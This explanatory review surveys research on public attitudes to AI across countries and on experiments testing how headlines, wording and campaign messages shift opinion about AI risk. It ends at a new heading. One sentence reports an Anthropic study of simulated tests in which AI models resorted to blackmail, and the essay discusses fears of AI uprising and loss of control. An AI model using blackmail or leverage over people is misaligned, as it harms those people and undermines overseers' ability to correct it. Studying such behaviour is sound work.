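People may worry less about AI if they trust their government to regulate it competently. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI, and few people in either country were mainly concerned about it. Only 22% of Greeks and 44% of Americans trusted theirs, and about half the people in each country were mainly concerned. But people who like AI may trust their government with it because they see little that needs regulating.

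Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, carried out between December 2019 and March 2020. The share of respondents who said AI had mostly been a good thing for society, rather than a bad one, ranged from 43% to 85%, with an average of 65%. People who trusted the government, the military, the media, scientists and business leaders were slightly more positive about AI.

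Rice and Wu also found that the economy a person lived in explained only 5% to 7% of the differences in opinion. This is compatible with the wide range between countries, from 43% to 85%, because people within each country disagree widely. Even where three-quarters call AI good, a quarter call it bad. The survey predates ChatGPT and did not include China. Rice and Wu also left out the 14% who refused, didn't know, or said "both" or "neither", which hides the ambivalence common in Japan and South Korea.

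Expectations about AI's effect on jobs follow national income much more closely than general concern about AI does. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that 55% of people in a typical high-income country expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 36% in a typical middle-income country. More people in middle-income countries were unsure (34% against 22%), but this accounts for only a little of the gap, since the shares are roughly 70% and 55% when unsure respondents are excluded. General concern was 40% in high-income countries and 31% in middle-income ones.

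South Koreans are among the most likely to expect AI to destroy jobs and widen inequality, but in 2026 only a small minority were mainly concerned about AI. Some people evidently expect these harms but still think AI is worth having or unavoidable. Japan doesn't fit either form of the economic explanation, since it is rich and has grown slowly for decades, but its people worry less about AI than people in most rich countries.

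Economic growth may still matter in other countries. In 2025, Ipsos reported in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* that excitement about AI seemed tied to how people saw the economy. SAN's *Most wealthy nations are scared of AI, but one is really excited* describes the "leapfrog" theory that people in poorer countries hope AI will let them skip stages of development, for example by bringing medical advice to places with few doctors. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam, told Damien Cave that Vietnamese workers are still cheap enough to compete with AI agents. If so, optimism there may fade as the agents get cheaper.

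Greater familiarity with AI does not explain why people in rich countries worry about it more. They have heard more about AI, but within Germany, 26% of those who had heard a lot were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. If hearing about AI caused worry, those who had heard a lot should be more concerned.

Government messaging could explain why China and Vietnam are so optimistic about AI. Husan Chahal, an AI risk researcher quoted by Damien Cave, says that many Asian governments present AI primarily as a tool for economic development. GZERO Media adds that one-party rule makes it very hard to organise opposition to data centres in China, so Chinese people hear fewer objections. In *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), itself an example of government messaging, the state news agency Xinhua instead credits practical benefits, stronger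 legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change.

In a 2019 Chinese study by Cui and Wu, described by Brauner and colleagues, people who used the media more saw greater benefits in AI but no smaller risks. The link with benefits was weaker among people for whom AI was personally relevant. The overall pattern fits the idea that official optimism raises hopes without reducing fears. But, as with nanotechnology, people who are already optimistic may simply read more about the subject.

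Government messaging can't fully explain why worry about AI differs between countries, because Japan has a free press and low worry. Americans have not come to like AI under a president who champions it. Singapore's government is among the keenest promoters of AI, but in GlobeScan's survey 30% of young Singaporeans called AI's dangers very serious, the same share as in the United Kingdom. That figure is also evidence against attributing low worry in China to Chinese culture, since about three-quarters of Singapore's citizens are ethnically Chinese.

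### Stories about intelligent machines

People may fear the kinds of machines they grew up reading about. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study AI and culture at Cambridge, have done the best-known work on this idea. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they sorted the ideas in some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mostly from the English-speaking world, into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

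| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people longer, healthier lives | Inhumanity: people lose what makes them human |
| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: AI companions satisfy people's desires | Alienation: people no longer want each other |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over their enemies | Uprising: AI turns that power on its makers |

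They argue that each hope is unstable and can turn into its fear, and that much depends on whether people stay in control. Extinction by AI belongs in the last row, because a machine that can win a war for its owners is also the one most able to overthrow them.

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then surveyed the British public about the eight narratives. According to Brauner and colleagues, only two of the eight aroused more optimism than concern, including the one that AI will make life easier. Respondents felt powerless over AI's development, which they thought companies and governments were driving. A quarter believed that AI meant robots, so stories about robots may affect answers about AI. But a survey in one country cannot show that different stories would have produced different fears.

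*Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, collects essays by specialists on how Japan, China, India, Russia and other places have pictured intelligent machines. The most familiar claim in this field is that Japanese fiction portrays robots as friends and Western fiction portrays them as threats. The usual examples are Astro Boy, the heroic robot child Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s, and *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot" and ends with robots killing almost all of humanity. Some writers trace the contrast to religion. In Shinto, spirits can live in natural things and objects, so the line between people and machines may seem less sharp than in Christianity.

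There is some evidence that religion is linked to different attitudes toward robots in different countries. Rice and Wu describe a 2023 study by Ikari and colleagues, who asked people in Japan and the United States how far robots deserve moral concern. In Japan, people who were more religious felt more concern for robots, as did those who believed more strongly that things have spirits. In the United States, more religious people felt less. The study doesn't show that these attitudes come from novels or films, and moral concern for robots is not the same as trusting AI with power.

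There is evidence against the stereotype that Japanese people are especially positive about robots. In the 2000s, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. However, many participants belonged to online communities for owners of a robot dog, so the sample was not typical. Fiction does not divide neatly by country either. Rogue machines and persecuted robots appear throughout Japanese comics and animation, and Western audiences have loved R2-D2 and WALL-E.

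Countries can also have low fear of AI without a tradition of friendly robots in fiction. In GlobeScan's data, Thailand and Italy are as calm about AI as Japan, though neither is known for a character like Astro Boy. Opinion in Japan is also changing faster than its fiction, since Pew found that young Japanese adults became more likely to be mainly concerned about AI between 2025 and 2026. Fiction may still shape what people picture when someone mentions AI, but there is little evidence that it explains why some countries worry more than others.

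### What people expect of a judge or a nurse

A different approach is to ask what people want from the person doing a job and whether they think a machine could provide it. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, with 10,000 people, 500 from each country. They recruited participants through an online panel and matched each sample to the country's population on age and gender.

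Participants first rated how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should have each of eight traits: warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how much AI "at its full potential" could have the same traits. Finally, they rated their fear of AI in each job from 0 to 100.

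For each person and job, the researchers counted the traits on which AI's potential reached or passed the level the job required. If someone thinks a judge needs 90 points of fairness and 60 of warmth, and that AI could reach 70 on fairness and 65 on warmth, AI gets one match, for warmth. The researchers preregistered the prediction that people with more matches for a job would be less afraid of AI in it.

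The prediction held, but the effect was tiny. Each extra match was associated with a drop in fear of about one point out of 100, and matches explained 0.4% of the variation in fear between individual answers.

The fit looked far better at the country level. When Dong and colleagues averaged the answers for each job in each country, matches explained 40% of the differences. Averaging over 500 people removes much of the variation between individuals, so a weak tendency can show up clearly. The researchers label this analysis exploratory, so the 40% is less secure than the preregistered result. Much of it also reflects differences between jobs, since the share fell to 15% once the analysis allowed for some jobs being more frightening than others in every country.

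The jobs in which people most and least fear AI are similar across countries. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists the least or second least feared in 17. People feared AI judges more than the model predicted from the match between AI's traits and the job's requirements. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests that control matters, since defendants can't ignore a judge the way readers can ignore a journalist.

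Average fear also differed between countries, by far more than chance would produce. It was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. The model does worst in these last three countries, where an explanation would be most useful. They were the only ones where more matches did not go with less fear. Dong and colleagues do not read much into this, since a few exceptions among 20 countries could be chance.

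They also checked national income, the rule of law, religiosity and several standard measures of national culture, including individualism. None correlated significantly with fear of AI in any of the six jobs. With only 20 countries, a correlation must be about 0.44 or stronger to be significant, so they could have missed weaker influences. Still, the result weakens the case for explaining Chinese or Japanese attitudes by collectivism, and for applying cultural theory to whole nations.

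## Experiments that change how AI is described

Experiments can test how descriptions of AI affect opinion by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions. If large groups then give different answers, the description is almost certainly the cause, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Surveys that compare countries cannot isolate the effect of what people have read about AI, because the countries also differ in other ways.

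### Two kinds of frame

In the best-known framing experiment, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group had the same options described as deaths, so that either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

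An equivalence frame restates the same facts in other words. For example, saying that 200 of 600 people will be saved is the same as saying that 400 will die. An AI version would tell one group that experts put the chance of extinction at 5%, and another that they put the chance of survival at 95%. An emphasis frame selects different facts, so people who read an article about faster medical diagnosis learn different things from people who read one about deepfakes, though both articles may be accurate.

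Someone whose choice changes with an equivalence frame is being inconsistent, since nothing about the situation has changed. An emphasis frame can add information, so someone who becomes more worried after reading about deepfakes may have learned something. Because most public argument about AI uses emphasis frames, a framing effect in these experiments is not by itself evidence that people are easy to manipulate.

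People usually hear more than one side of an issue. In experiments published in 2007, the American political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave participants opposing arguments on issues such as a proposal to limit urban growth. When the arguments were equally strong, they roughly cancelled out, and people ended up close to the view their own values suggested. A strong argument beat a weak one, even when participants heard the weak one more often. In later work, people who heard the two sides at different times tended to give more weight to whichever they heard last. An experiment that shows each person only one side therefore measures how far a frame moves people when they hear no opposing argument.

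### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction by AI draws concern away from the harms AI already causes. Richards and colleagues made a version of it when they argued against the CAIS statement. The largest test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), consisted of three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

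Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about existential risk, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

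As expected, the existential headlines strengthened participants' beliefs about existential risk. On a five-point scale of how likely AI was to cause such outcomes or be capable of causing them, the average rating rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one participant in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, the average rose by 0.31, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

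In six of the seven estimates that Hoes and Gilardi report, people who read headlines about extinction rated AI's immediate harms higher. If the headlines had distracted people from those harms, the ratings should have been lower.

| What people judged about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
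| Whether AI could cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI could cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| How significant they would be | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| How significant they would be | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

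The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where readers of existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass by luck alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards. This moved the P value for the fall from far below 0.05 to just above it.

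Adjustment reduces the risk of reporting effects that don't exist. But this paper's main finding is that an effect is absent, and a stricter test makes that easier to conclude. The better reason to doubt the fall is that it did not recur in Study 3, which had more people. The P value reported for Study 3 implies that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

Even so, the two results differ by about half a point, more than chance would usually produce. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and Study 3 did not include Britain. Each person in Study 2 also rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while each person in Study 3 rated all of them. There may be a small distraction effect in Britain, though nothing else in the data suggests one.

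People in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the two about equally when asked how significant each would be if it happened, which suggests that many were not picturing the end of humanity. Judging a harm more likely is also not quite the same as caring about it more, although the paper's summary describes the result as greater concern.

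Rating scales are also a lenient test of distraction, because respondents don't have to choose between concerns. The researchers asked people to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which come closer to a real choice, but their article's test of distraction relies on the ratings.

Many people who make the distraction argument are concerned with institutions rather than newspaper readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, reconstructs their argument as the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, and helps companies turn the conversation to the future. The paper questions each step. It argues, for example, that companies also talk a great deal about immediate harms because those harms threaten their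 brands. But it accepts that talk of future systems could distract if it is very abstract and openly plays down current harms.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, regulation and the choice of experts are affected. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

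The policy record from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the CAIS statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held the same week, devoted three of its four discussions of risk to misuse of the most advanced systems, unpredictable leaps in their abilities and loss of control. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so spending more of them on one risk leaves fewer for others, whereas people filling in a rating scale can rate every risk as serious.

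### The same text with and without humanlike language

Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about, but a subtler test keeps the content the same and changes only the wording. Critics of AI companies and journalists often object to anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it were a person. The usual example is calling a chatbot's false statement a "hallucination", since the word suggests that the system perceives things. The objection assumes that such words change what readers believe.

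Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested that assumption on Americans with no background in computer science. They edited two versions each of published explanatory articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as Netflix and Amazon. One version of the text on language models says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". One version of the text on recommendation systems says that the systems influence what people buy, while the other says that companies use the systems to influence people.

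Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, and answered questions again. A fifth group read warnings instead: excerpts from a CAIS paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The researchers collected 900 responses between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 from people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

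The table gives the average change on three of the thirteen outcomes, all on five-point scales. A positive number means a better view of AI's effect on society, more faith in safety testing, or more agreement that people may lose control of AI.

| Text | Effect on society | Safety testing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
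| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Warnings of danger | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The two wordings differed by an average of about 0.03 points in how they changed people's ratings of AI's effect on society. The warnings lowered those ratings by 0.40 points, though only 97 people read them. Ratings in the other groups rose slightly, so the gap between a warning and a neutral explanation was about half a point.

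The questions about loss of control changed between the two rounds, so the drop in that column doesn't show that the warnings reassured people. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read the warnings. This suggests the warnings raised fear of losing control, though Hou and colleagues tested the change within each group and found the evidence inconclusive.

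### What a Bayes factor adds

An ordinary significance test cannot show that wording makes no difference. A large P value may mean there is no effect, or that the study was too small to find one. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here, one hypothesis is that the true difference between the wordings is exactly zero, and the other is that there is some difference. Testing the latter requires an assumption about the size of the difference. For five-point scales, the researchers assumed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point, so that most plausible effects lie within a point in either direction.

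For the effect on society, the observed difference was close to zero. The no-effect hypothesis predicts a result like that, whereas the hypothesis that wording matters spreads its predictions over a much wider range, so the Bayes factor was 8.21 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds, as in the example of the three readers and the company bosses. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that wording mattered or didn't should end up giving it about an 11% chance of mattering. By convention, a factor above 3 counts as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence. With both technologies combined, twelve of the thirteen outcomes had factors above 3 in favour of no effect. For the warnings, the factor was 147,324 in favour of a changed view of society.

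The result depends on the assumed size of the effect. A tiny difference is stronger evidence against an alternative hypothesis that predicts large effects than against one that predicts small effects. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with an assumed spread half as wide and describe the results as generally consistent. But under that assumption, the number of outcomes with a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect fell from seven to two of thirteen for language models, and from ten to three of thirteen for recommendation systems. The rest became inconclusive.

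The experiment provides good evidence that humanlike wording does not shift opinion by half a point in one sitting, and weaker evidence against shifts of a tenth of a point. It bears even less on whether vocabulary limits thought, because the participants all already had words for both ways of describing a machine.

Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various mishaps. The plain versions, which named companies as the ones acting, did not noticeably shift blame towards developers, although wording might have been expected to affect blame most.

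Hou and colleagues also had people describe a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. Those who read the warnings used more humanlike language afterwards. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is 2.67, which is in the range they treat as inconclusive elsewhere.

### Benefits, risks and electricity

Experiments that contrast AI's benefits with its risks have mostly found that the emphasis affects people's views. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), Americans in a national sample who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing machines from films, made no difference. Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen reported in *Science Communication* in 2025 that articles on AI's benefits or risks affected Americans' support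 for developing it.

Credible scientists have published both hopeful and gloomy accounts of AI's effect on the environment, which makes this topic a cleaner case. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. One group read a paragraph about how AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Another read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and a control group read neither.

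| Outcome, from −100 to +100 | Control group average | Effect of hopeful text | Effect of gloomy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (may be chance) | +5.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | not given here | +1.8 (may be chance) | −10.5 |

Beliefs about the environment changed about five times as much as support for rules. Part of the change in beliefs is probably recall, since people had read a paragraph about electricity a few minutes before answering a question about it. The change in views about humanity is more informative because the text never mentioned humanity. A single bad fact about electricity made people gloomier about AI as a whole, but a good fact did not make them more hopeful.

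That asymmetry may be due to the texts. The gloomy one was about AI in general and named ChatGPT, while the hopeful one was about heating and cooling buildings. The hopeful text did raise support for subsidising AI in heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points, as one would expect if people apply what they read to its specific subject.

Brodeur and colleagues also attributed half of the texts to a scientist and half to a news article, and the source made almost no difference. It mattered much more in the second nanotechnology experiment, but people could easily guess those experts' values, and they can infer much less from the label "a scientist". Reading any of the paragraphs made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by four or five points out of 100, perhaps because they had not realised how much there was to know.

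### A German test

Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States, but *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication With and About AI* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments run in Germany in August 2025. In the first, 862 adults read an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some read a version that stressed progress, and others one that stressed risk and accountability. The versions also differed in whether they described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, precise and objective, or neither.

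The researchers report that the progress version raised trust in AI by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, but this figure applies only to people whose article gave the chatbot neither description. Their coefficients imply the following levels of trust, relative to the lowest group.

| Description of the chatbot | Article stressing risk | Article stressing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
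| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Framing the article around progress or risk affected trust only when the article said nothing reassuring about the chatbot. When either reassuring description was added, the two versions produced almost the same trust. An emphasis frame can therefore lose its effect when a few extra words give readers another reason for confidence, which resembles Chong and Druckman's finding on opposing arguments.

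These results can be reconciled with Hou and colleagues' finding that humanlike wording hardly matters, because calling a chatbot empathetic or precise is a claim about how good it is, while replacing "thinks" with "processes" mostly isn't. Describing the chatbot as precise also had the larger and more reliable effect, so the German results give little support to the fear that humanlike descriptions are what win people's trust.

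In the second experiment, 868 other adults read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, then talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. The article had no reliable direct effect on how they rated the chatbot. The progress version made people slightly less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points.

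Some participants in the German experiments also answered carelessly. Silva Luna and colleagues had preregistered a rule to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. The rule would have removed about three-quarters of the participants in each experiment, so before analysing the results they relaxed it to five blocks. Careless answers make real effects harder to detect, which is another reason to be careful with findings of no difference.

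### After the questionnaire

All these experiments measured opinion within minutes of reading, and none surveyed participants again a month later. The half-point effect of the warnings in Hou and colleagues' study might therefore have vanished by the next day. Brodeur and colleagues call for research on how long such effects last and on what repeated exposure does.

Repetition could make small effects large. A person who reads that AI "thinks" several times a day for years gets more exposure than any experiment can provide in 38 minutes, the average time people took in Hou and colleagues' study. Participants also arrive with years of such reading behind them. By February 2024, when Hoes and Gilardi began their study, Americans had been through the CAIS statement and months of news about it. Their control group had therefore already been exposed to warnings of extinction by AI, and just hadn't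 read another five headlines that day. If the warnings of 2023 had already drawn people's concern away from bias, this design would have missed it.

Outside experiments, people also choose what they read. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators and found that supporters were more likely to follow technology news and watch science fiction. As with nanotechnology, enthusiasts may seek out the subject, so the frames people see may partly reflect opinions they already hold.

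Brewer and colleagues also included opposing views, which was unusual. They showed people tweets that presented AI images as real art, tweets that voiced artists' concerns or outrage, or a set with competing interpretations. Hoes and Gilardi gave each group headlines of only one kind. A reader in 2026 was more likely to see a company head's warning and a president calling it a hoax on the same page, and experiments that show only one side can't be used to predict how people respond to both.

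The samples are also narrow. Hou and colleagues required English as a primary language, and Hoes and Gilardi recruited only in the United States and Britain. None of these experiments took place in India or China, where surveys find very different starting opinions about AI. Someone who expects AI to bring prosperity may dismiss a warning, or may find it more surprising, and so more informative, than an American who has heard dozens would.

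The main results are also averages over all participants, so a null result for humanlike wording or distraction could arise because cultural groups moved in opposite directions, as they did in the first nanotechnology experiment. Checking this would take several times as many participants, because each cultural group would need to be large enough to show an effect by itself.

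## Tests of arguments and campaign messages

The experiments on headlines and wording show that reading about AI can change opinions for at least a few minutes. Campaigners have to pick one argument or slogan out of dozens, and several organisations have tested options on the public. Most of these tests are small, and most of the people who ran them want the public to worry more about AI.

### Ten arguments and one about music

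In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace describes a "small and scrappy" survey she ran with Nathan Young. They questioned about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant first gave a p(doom), here the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Participants then read one text, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again, so the survey measured credibility and persuasion in the same people.

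Ten of the eleven texts gave reasons to think that AI threatens humanity. The eleventh, a control, was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to music production, but Grace and Young introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom).

The claim about music is plausible, so someone who takes "compelling" to mean "I agree with this" should rate it highly, even though it isn't a reason to expect extinction. If many people read the question that way, a high rating is weak evidence that an argument has changed anyone's mind. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

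In the main round, 65% of people gave the same probability twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. If the texts had no effect, and people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a gap that large would still appear about one time in fifteen. The average p(doom) was 24%, and the ten real arguments raised it by an average of 1.3 points. About 45 people read each text, so the ranking of the arguments is very uncertain, but those that raised p(doom) most were about human affairs getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a rival species raised it less. That fits polls in which more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone.

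In some of the smaller rounds, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. The sample is very small, but chance would rarely produce a split this uneven. Chong and Druckman's work suggests that opposing arguments of equal strength should roughly cancel out. Here the counterarguments came last and nobody answered them, which may have given them an advantage.

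The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising p(doom), even though campaigners often rely on it. A commenter on Grace's post gave a likely reason. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, with 5% as the example, but more than half of the participants already had a higher p(doom) than that (the median was 11%). Someone who starts at 20% and learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate, so a campaign could reassure people by quoting a figure that its own staff find frightening.

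The answer format also made a large difference. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave much lower probabilities before they had read anything. Young suspects that buttons marked "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice, so some of those changes were not the result of persuasion. Buttons can hide real changes, since a person who moves from 6% to 20% presses the same button both times.

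In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports that 79 of 100 people said a short text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about a fifth of the people in the AI Impacts survey raised their estimates. The two studies used different texts, but they also measured change differently. Wilson asked people whether their concern had changed, and offered three answers for greater concern and one for less. The study had no comparison group, and 20 of the 100 people were recruited from friends and family. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored best among the four texts, though the differences between them could easily be chance.

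### Choosing the best and the worst

Another weakness of ratings is that people can give every message a 4. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, prevents this by making people choose between messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used it to find which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each of the 1,063 participants saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and weakest on each screen.

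The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as weakest from the number of times they picked it as strongest, then divide by the number of times they saw it. In this invented example, the same four messages appear together on 100 screens.

| Message | Picked as strongest | Picked as weakest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 40 | 15 | +25% |
| A message that divides people | 37 | 37 | 0 |
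| A message that hardly anyone notices | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Extinction | 15 | 40 | −25% |

Two messages with the same score can differ in how much they divide people. A campaign that wants a devoted minority might choose the more divisive message, while a campaign that wants to avoid making enemies might choose neither.

Messages about jobs did best in the real test, followed by those about children. The three messages about children performed most consistently. Messages about weapons did modestly well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the test, calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". That overstates the result, because the full paper places existential risk fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24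 and second to last in some other groups.

MaxDiff scores always add up to zero because every screen produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six would work well on their own. The test also had no control message and did not ask participants about their beliefs before and after. It shows that people prefer warnings about jobs to warnings about extinction when they see them side by side, but it does not show that warnings about extinction are ineffective.

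Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero. A better-written message about extinction might have scored higher, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and say they aim to mobilise the public. They have no obvious motive to play down extinction, since they take that risk seriously. Their strategy is to begin with concerns about jobs and children, hoping the resulting rules on safety testing, audits and legal liability will also restrain more dangerous systems. They acknowledge that such a campaign could achieve parental controls for chatbots and go no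 further.

### From a choice on a screen to a signature

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) checked what people did after reading a political message, not just what they said they would do. In October and early November 2024, they ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, a real petition site.

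| Group | Politicians should intervene | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic statement | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced statement | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic statement | +6.7 points | no clear change |

The pessimistic statement was about worse working conditions and fewer jobs, similar to the theme that ranked first in the MaxDiff test a year later. It made people want government action but did not make them more willing to sign. The politician in the statement also promised to protect workers, so some readers may have felt that someone was already dealing with the problem. Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in focus groups, where people cared a lot about jobs but seldom saw their own employment as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

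Across all the groups, about 43% said they would sign a petition, and around 3% did. The survey company allowed the link only at the end of the questionnaire, which must have reduced the number of signatures. Even so, a test based on what people say they would do could favor messages that appeal to the roughly 40% who say they would sign but don't.

Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic one mostly affected people who had been optimistic, and the optimistic one mostly affected pessimists. The researchers found no significant differences by political ideology, although cultural cognition predicts that people will absorb whatever fits their group's outlook. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects had disappeared, and those who had read a statement held the same policy views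 as those who hadn't. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen, which may have drawn people's attention elsewhere.

### Do people shut out talk of extinction?

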